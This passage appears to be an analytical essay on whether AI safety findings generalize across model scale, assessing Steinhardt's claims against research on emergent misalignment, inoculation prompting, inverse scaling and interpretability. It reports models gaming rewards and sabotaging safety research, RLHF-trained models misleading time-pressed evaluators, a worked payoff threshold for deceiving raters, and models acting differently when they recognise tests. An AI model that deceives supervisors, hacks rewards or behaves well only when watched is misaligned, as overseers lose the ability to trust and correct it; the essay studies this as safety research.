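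Soligo and colleagues asked in 2026 why models learn the broad behaviour when the narrow one would fit the data. They taught a model to give bad medical advice and little else by penalizing changes to its answers on other subjects. But the broad solution reached a lower loss for the same size of change to the model and withstood random disturbances better, so ordinary training favours it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning schedules on one model and one dataset, and none combined a similar or lower training loss with better behaviour elsewhere.

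Stopping training early sometimes prevents misalignment. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, models had learned 93% of the task on average before misalignment appeared. With bad medical advice it appeared much sooner, and stopping early prevented it only when the model had learned less than 90% of what it could have. Part of the difference may come from the test, because its questions are about harm and safety, which are close to medical advice.

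Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether the effect occurs in larger models. They reproduced it in GPT-4o and tried 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. Insecure code caused consistent misalignment in only two of the 12, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Bad medical advice caused it in all 12. Larger models were more susceptible in both cases, with correlations of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. This supports Steinhardt's general thesis, because a finding about one model held for much larger ones, but the finding itself counts against his forecast.

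Some measurements are unreliable, however. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but that this apparent improvement was largely due to differences in response length.

### Reward hacking and inoculation

Insecure-code datasets are artificial, but Anthropic found the same kind of generalization in a more realistic setting. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious actors. In one test it tried to sabotage safety research 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in chats, but it remained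 misaligned when it worked as an agent.

One remedy that worked was to state in the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment largely disappeared. This technique is called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for or excuses the unwanted behaviour, and they remove it afterwards.

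Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate the method with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model fine-tuned on these answers normally learns both habits. If every training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English but still often uses capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. In a separate study with the same title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts generally worked better as inoculations if they brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training.

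The method also works against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated it for three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The answers in the training data were unchanged, which makes this a strong example of a weak signal determining how a model generalizes.

Replications have had mixed results. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both Anthropic's effect and the remedy, inoculation, on the open model Llama-3.3-70B. They note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

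Jose and Stastny also tried an apparently much stronger signal. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to endorse this view, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. The effect of a signal evidently depends on more than how much information it contains. Jose and Stastny suggest that training on documents can create a new association but does not easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

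Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that misalignment can return after inoculation when a prompt resembles the training data. Inoculated models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". Diluting the insecure code with good chat answers had a similar problem. GPT-4o models trained on these mixtures were misaligned less than 0.4% of the time on standard questions, but when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate for a mixture with 90% insecure code was 25%.

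### How many bits does "do what humans want" take?

Steinhardt inferred that picking out "do what humans actually want" would take few additional bits of information. There is good evidence that a small amount of training can be enough. After training on insecure code made a model misaligned, OpenAI brought its misalignment back to 0% with 120 examples of secure code, even though those examples were not about ethics.

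Conditional misalignment can increase the information needed to specify a model's behaviour. One bit is enough to choose between two ways of behaving. But if a model can behave either way in each of *k* kinds of situation, there are 2^k possible policies, and choosing one can take up to *k* bits. Models tend to extend a behaviour from one situation to others, so these policies are not equally likely, but developers cannot assume that a model that behaves well on ordinary questions will behave well elsewhere.

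The information used in training must also favor the right behavior. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, including Steinhardt, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After the training, the models were better at convincing these evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for reading and 18% for programming.

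CoinRun's original training levels contained no information about which of two goals was right. Human feedback can be worse, because every wrong answer that an evaluator approves is evidence that the goal is to convince the evaluator rather than to be correct. Collecting more of the same feedback would not fix this. The result shows that the problem Steinhardt described can arise without a scheming model, from ordinary training and evaluators who are short of time. It does not refute him, since he had not expected supervising outputs alone to provide the missing information.

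In June 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a more general reason for pessimism. He argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment, because false beliefs cause failures that lead a model to correct them in any setting, while nothing comparable corrects its goals. In CoinRun, for example, an agent that misjudges a jump falls into a pit, but one that ignores the coin still finishes the level. The quick re-alignment of OpenAI's model is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, since good behaviour also generalized from a few examples. However, the researchers knew that the model was misaligned and had correct examples ready. Steinhardt's inference looks sound when developers have that knowledge and those examples, but much weaker otherwise.

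### Why the 8 out of 10 has no exact score

On Steinhardt's scale from 0 (random) to 10 (as intended), the replicated CoinRun agent scores 0.8. It got the coin in 59% of levels, which closed only 8% of the gap between the 55.5% baseline and a perfect result. Ignoring the baseline would raise its score to about 6. GPT-4o trained on insecure code would score 8 on the eight selected questions and 9.4 on the 48 registered ones, if every answer that was not misaligned counted as intended. A conditionally misaligned model would score close to 10 until a prompt contained its trigger.

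Steinhardt did not specify which situations to include, how to weight them, or how much worse a harmful error is than a harmless one. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal is far from random, so it could score well on his scale while being more dangerous than an agent that does nothing useful. OpenAI's weak-to-strong measure avoids some of these problems because it defines which scores count as 0% and 100% on a particular task.

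## Findings he did not choose, and the case of deceptive models

Steinhardt picked adversarial examples and data efficiency in 2022, after both findings had held up through several changes in the field. They show that some findings last, but not what share do, because anyone who looks back for lasting findings will find a few. Findings that other people chose for other reasons are a better test of his claim.

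### Tasks on which larger models did worse

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that offered prizes for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. The organizers received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. They checked each one on models from several companies, including private models that the entrants could not tune their tasks to. In one winning task, the model had to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones more often corrected it. Another task redefined π as 462 and asked a question that depended on the new value. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt.

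Most of these findings soon failed to hold for a larger model. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM. The largest version of PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still got worse with size on only four tasks. It improved throughout on one task, and on the other six it fell and then rose.

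Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest that performance falls and then recovers because each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as correcting a sentence instead of copying it. On this account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task and score worse than small ones, while large models can ignore it. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the four remaining trends flat or U-shaped. But the recovery was often incomplete, and on several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

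So seven of 11 carefully checked findings failed on the next larger model. That rate probably overstates how often findings in the field fail, because the contest paid for surprising results, which are probably more fragile than most. Steinhardt could also reply that these findings were trends, which he had said would keep breaking, but his claim about data efficiency describes a trend too. That trend differs from the contest's because there was a plausible reason for it to continue, while researchers had no good explanation of why larger models failed the contest's tasks until after the trends had reversed.

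Newer studies have found more cases where scaling up makes results worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they reason for longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger open models, with up to 405 billion parameters, do worse than smaller ones. These problems make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. Reversals do occur, but they seem to be exceptions. Some of the 115 may also be flukes, since any large set of problems will contain a few on which the smaller models happen to do better.

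Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, made small models worse and helped only very large ones. Steinhardt thinks small models could not produce a long chain of correct steps, and that their faulty reasoning made their answers worse. In tests by Wei and colleagues, the technique similarly lowered a 1-billion-parameter model's scores on several tasks and helped models with 8 billion or more parameters on almost all of them. A researcher who had only small models would have had good evidence against the method that today's reasoning models depend on.

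### Induction heads and circuits

The comparison with aliens studying *E. coli* suggested that findings about mechanisms generalize better than findings about behaviour. Interpretability research offers a way to check this. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have components called attention heads that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some of these, called induction heads, complete repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later has "Ada" again, an induction head uses the first occurrence to make "Lovelace" a more likely next word.

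Researchers discovered induction heads in transformers with only two layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that they also play a major role in how large models learn from their prompts. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies a second mechanism: certain heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as naming a country's capital. Some of these heads did not behave like induction heads.

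Steinhardt helped to settle which mechanism matters more. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks. Because some heads partly do both jobs, they also tested disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random. Disabling function-vector heads lowered it much more, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

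The existence of induction heads therefore generalized well, but their importance for few-shot learning did not. Scale is only part of the reason. Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to measurement. The earlier work measured how much better a model predicts the 500th word fragment of a text than the 50th. Induction heads matter for this in all but the smaller models, but it is a different ability from learning a task from examples. Induction heads appeared early in training, and many function-vector heads started out as induction heads before changing function.

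Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied circuits, the small parts of a network that do particular tasks. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others use this to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name. Individual heads sometimes stopped doing their job partway through training and others took over, but the procedure stayed the same. It was also largely the same in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

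All of these models belong to the Pythia family and learned from the same data. If shared ancestry weakens the analogy with biology, then this similarity also weakens the evidence. Tigges and colleagues also chose tasks that small models could do, and they warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

Whether a mechanism carries over also depends on which of its properties is being compared. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of Pythia with nine training runs each. The heads consistently emerged after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their position in the network varied considerably.

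Interpretability researchers had generally held that single neurons, the smallest units of a network, mix unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They therefore built tools such as sparse autoencoders. The belief about neurons is now in dispute as well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Steinhardt co-wrote, found that neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as those tools do.

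Their result is compatible with a neuron serving different functions at different times, so the original observation may hold even if the conclusion that neurons are the wrong unit to study turns out to be mistaken. In that case, better analysis, rather than a new capability, will have overturned the conclusion.

### A 4,000-fold increase in size

In September 2026, *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) tested whether three laws from earlier work on networks with 12,000 parameters would hold in new networks with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters. Ootani wrote down what would count as success or failure for each law before training the new networks, and so could choose which laws to test but not which ones passed. The laws concern grokking, the sudden late improvement that Steinhardt had used as an example of emergence. The networks learned arithmetic tables with only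 100 entries.

The first law sets a ceiling on accuracy. If the training data leave out whole rows of a table, no method can work out the missing entries. Leaving out none, one, two or three rows limits accuracy on the test entries to 100%, 71%, 43% or 14%, respectively. Across 144 runs, no network's final accuracy was significantly above its ceiling, and networks of every size grokked less often as the ceiling fell. But this law could hardly have failed, because the ceiling depends on the information in the data, not on the network. Ootani also counted a run as grokking only if it reached 70% accuracy, which is just below the 71% ceiling and far above the 43% and 14% ceilings.

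The second law was a real test. Ootani gave the two numbers in each sum separate codes and varied how much the codes disagreed. More disagreement had delayed grokking in the original networks, and it did so again at all three sizes, with correlations of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.84 against a required 0.5. But the delays themselves grew. With the greatest disagreement, six of the 12 smallest networks grokked within the allotted training and none of the larger ones did. At a middle level, lower learning rates and three times as much training did not rescue the largest networks. (The paper gives the smallest networks' success rate at that level as 7 of 12 in one place and 1 of 12 in another, so the size of the drop there is unclear.)

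The third law concerned weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Earlier work had found that a middle value was best, but in the new runs the highest value did just as well, even in networks with 12,000 parameters. Changing the training procedure was enough to break this law, without any increase in network size.

Both laws that held follow from properties of the task that Ootani could calculate before training, whereas the third described how one training set-up behaved. This hints that findings of the first kind deserve more trust. But the tasks stayed tiny and the larger networks gained no new abilities, so the study does not test the hardest part of Steinhardt's claim, that findings still hold when new abilities emerge.

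### The threshold objection

Steinhardt's claim does not cover an AI that is already deceptive and much smarter than people. He thought anyone who had built such a system would already have lost, so the aim must be to steer training away from producing one. This limit makes the claim easier to defend, but the approach works only if findings about safer models stay true right up to the dangerous point and researchers recognize that point before they reach it.

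Nate Soares doubts that they can. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he argues that an AI able to seize power would be in a situation unlike any it had met in training, and that theories about complicated systems often fail when they are first used in new conditions. A town that makes Bob its mock dictator and watches him behave well learns little about what he would do with a real army. Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions for everything people could observe, but would fail for a spacecraft close to the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

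Soares thinks deception is especially likely to reappear. He argues in *Truth and advantage* that deceiving its operators can help an AI achieve some objectives, and that this is a fact about the world rather than about the AI. *Deep deceptiveness* adds that as an AI becomes more general, skills that look harmless individually will tend to combine in ways that exploit this fact. On this view, evidence that training made a weaker model honest might not apply to a stronger one, even if developers trained both the same way.

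Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a related objection in an online discussion with Steinhardt. Steinhardt's example of an informative experiment was a test of whether larger models cope better or worse with unfamiliar inputs. Researchers had disagreed about the answer, and Steinhardt had wrongly guessed "worse". Yudkowsky replied that neither answer had any clear relevance to alignment. Like Soares, he expected abilities to generalize further than alignment, whatever the experiment showed. He also thought that nothing resembling the full problem would appear until it was nearly too late. His objection was to the findings' relevance, so it would apply even if they all generalized.

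A reader of Soares's post replied that the Wright brothers were able to solve the problem of control because they made their machines more capable. They learned to steer by flying better and better gliders, and they collected their own aerodynamic data when much of the accepted data turned out to be wrong. This is a good reply for problems that show up early and do limited damage, but a deceptive model, unlike a glider, may behave differently because it is being tested.

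Newton's example also supports both sides. Soares concedes that Newtonian mechanics is good enough to put a satellite into orbit, and for that reason he recommends keeping the first critical task as small as possible. The disagreement is then about how far beyond the tested range a system must go, and whether any anomalies will be visible beforehand. Steinhardt told the institute's researchers that he expected many similarities and many differences between current and future systems, and that he used to put too much weight on past trends.

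### When deception pays

In February 2023 Steinhardt published a follow-up that addressed the threshold problem and proposed two principles for predicting emergence. The first is that an ability will probably appear eventually if it would help a model reduce its training loss, even if current models show little of it. The second is that more complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones as models and datasets grow, as happened with chain-of-thought reasoning.

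He applied the principles to deception, which he defined as misleading a supervisor instead of doing the task because this earns at least as much reward. The definition does not require intent. Suppose that human raters give a good honest answer 6 points out of 7, a deceptive answer 6.5 if they don't notice and 1 if they do. If *p* is the chance of escaping notice, deception pays when

6.5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 6

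which means *p* must exceed 5/5.5, or about 91%. A model that would succeed 90% of the time has no reason to try, and one that would succeed 92% of the time has a reason to do it always. Steinhardt expected a smoother change in practice, because the chance of success differs from question to question. A harsher penalty postpones the change but does not prevent it. If a caught deception cost 10 points instead of earning 1, the threshold would rise to about 97%.

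The finding that a model does not deceive its raters could hold in every test and still be false of the next model. This example conflicts with reading the 2022 post as a claim that every empirical finding generalizes. By Steinhardt's own standard, the finding would be a poor choice of generalization, and a better one would be that models learn what the reward favours once they are able to. His argument is therefore consistent with part of Soares's point about behaviour, but it relies on a regularity in training to predict where behaviour will change.

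Steinhardt thought it more than 50% likely that emergent deception and emergent optimization would both lead to reward hacking in future models. He used "optimization" to mean choosing from a wide range of actions according to their long-term consequences. Wen, Zhong and colleagues provided good support for the prediction about deception when they found that training on human ratings made models better at convincing people of wrong answers.

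For the optimization half, Steinhardt cited experiments in which agents exploited their reward functions more when they were trained longer, had larger networks or could control their actions more precisely. Anthropic's later work on real coding tasks also produced reward hacking, but the researchers had told the model about the cheats, so the result is weak evidence that a model would find them by planning ahead.

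Reward hacking alone can't confirm the mechanism Steinhardt proposed. An agent may cheat because it planned ahead, or because it picked up a crude shortcut in training, and he didn't say what evidence would distinguish the two.

### If a model can recognize a test

Low rates of bad behaviour are harder to interpret if a model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a new model misbehaves less often in a test than its predecessor did, and also says more often that it is being tested. It may have better values, or it may behave better only because it recognised the test.

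Such a result would make the new model's good behaviour in the test weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere. It would not prove that the model was hiding worse intentions, and a model that mentions a test may not be acting on that belief. A model could recognize a test without being much smarter than people, so this problem could arise well before the point at which Steinhardt expected measurement to fail.

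Steinhardt proposed resolving this kind of ambiguity through interpretability, with tools better than those of 2022 but "within reach". The tools have since improved. OpenAI's discovery of a few features that control misalignment in GPT-4o is the kind of result he hoped for, and Arora and colleagues can trace circuits directly through a model's neurons. But OpenAI's researchers had caused the misalignment themselves and knew it was there, which made it easier to find than aims a model had concealed.

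Steinhardt needed only enough information to tell an honest model from one that fools its supervisors, not a complete account. But he described a signal good enough to guide training towards the honest model, and finding a known fault in a finished model falls short of that.
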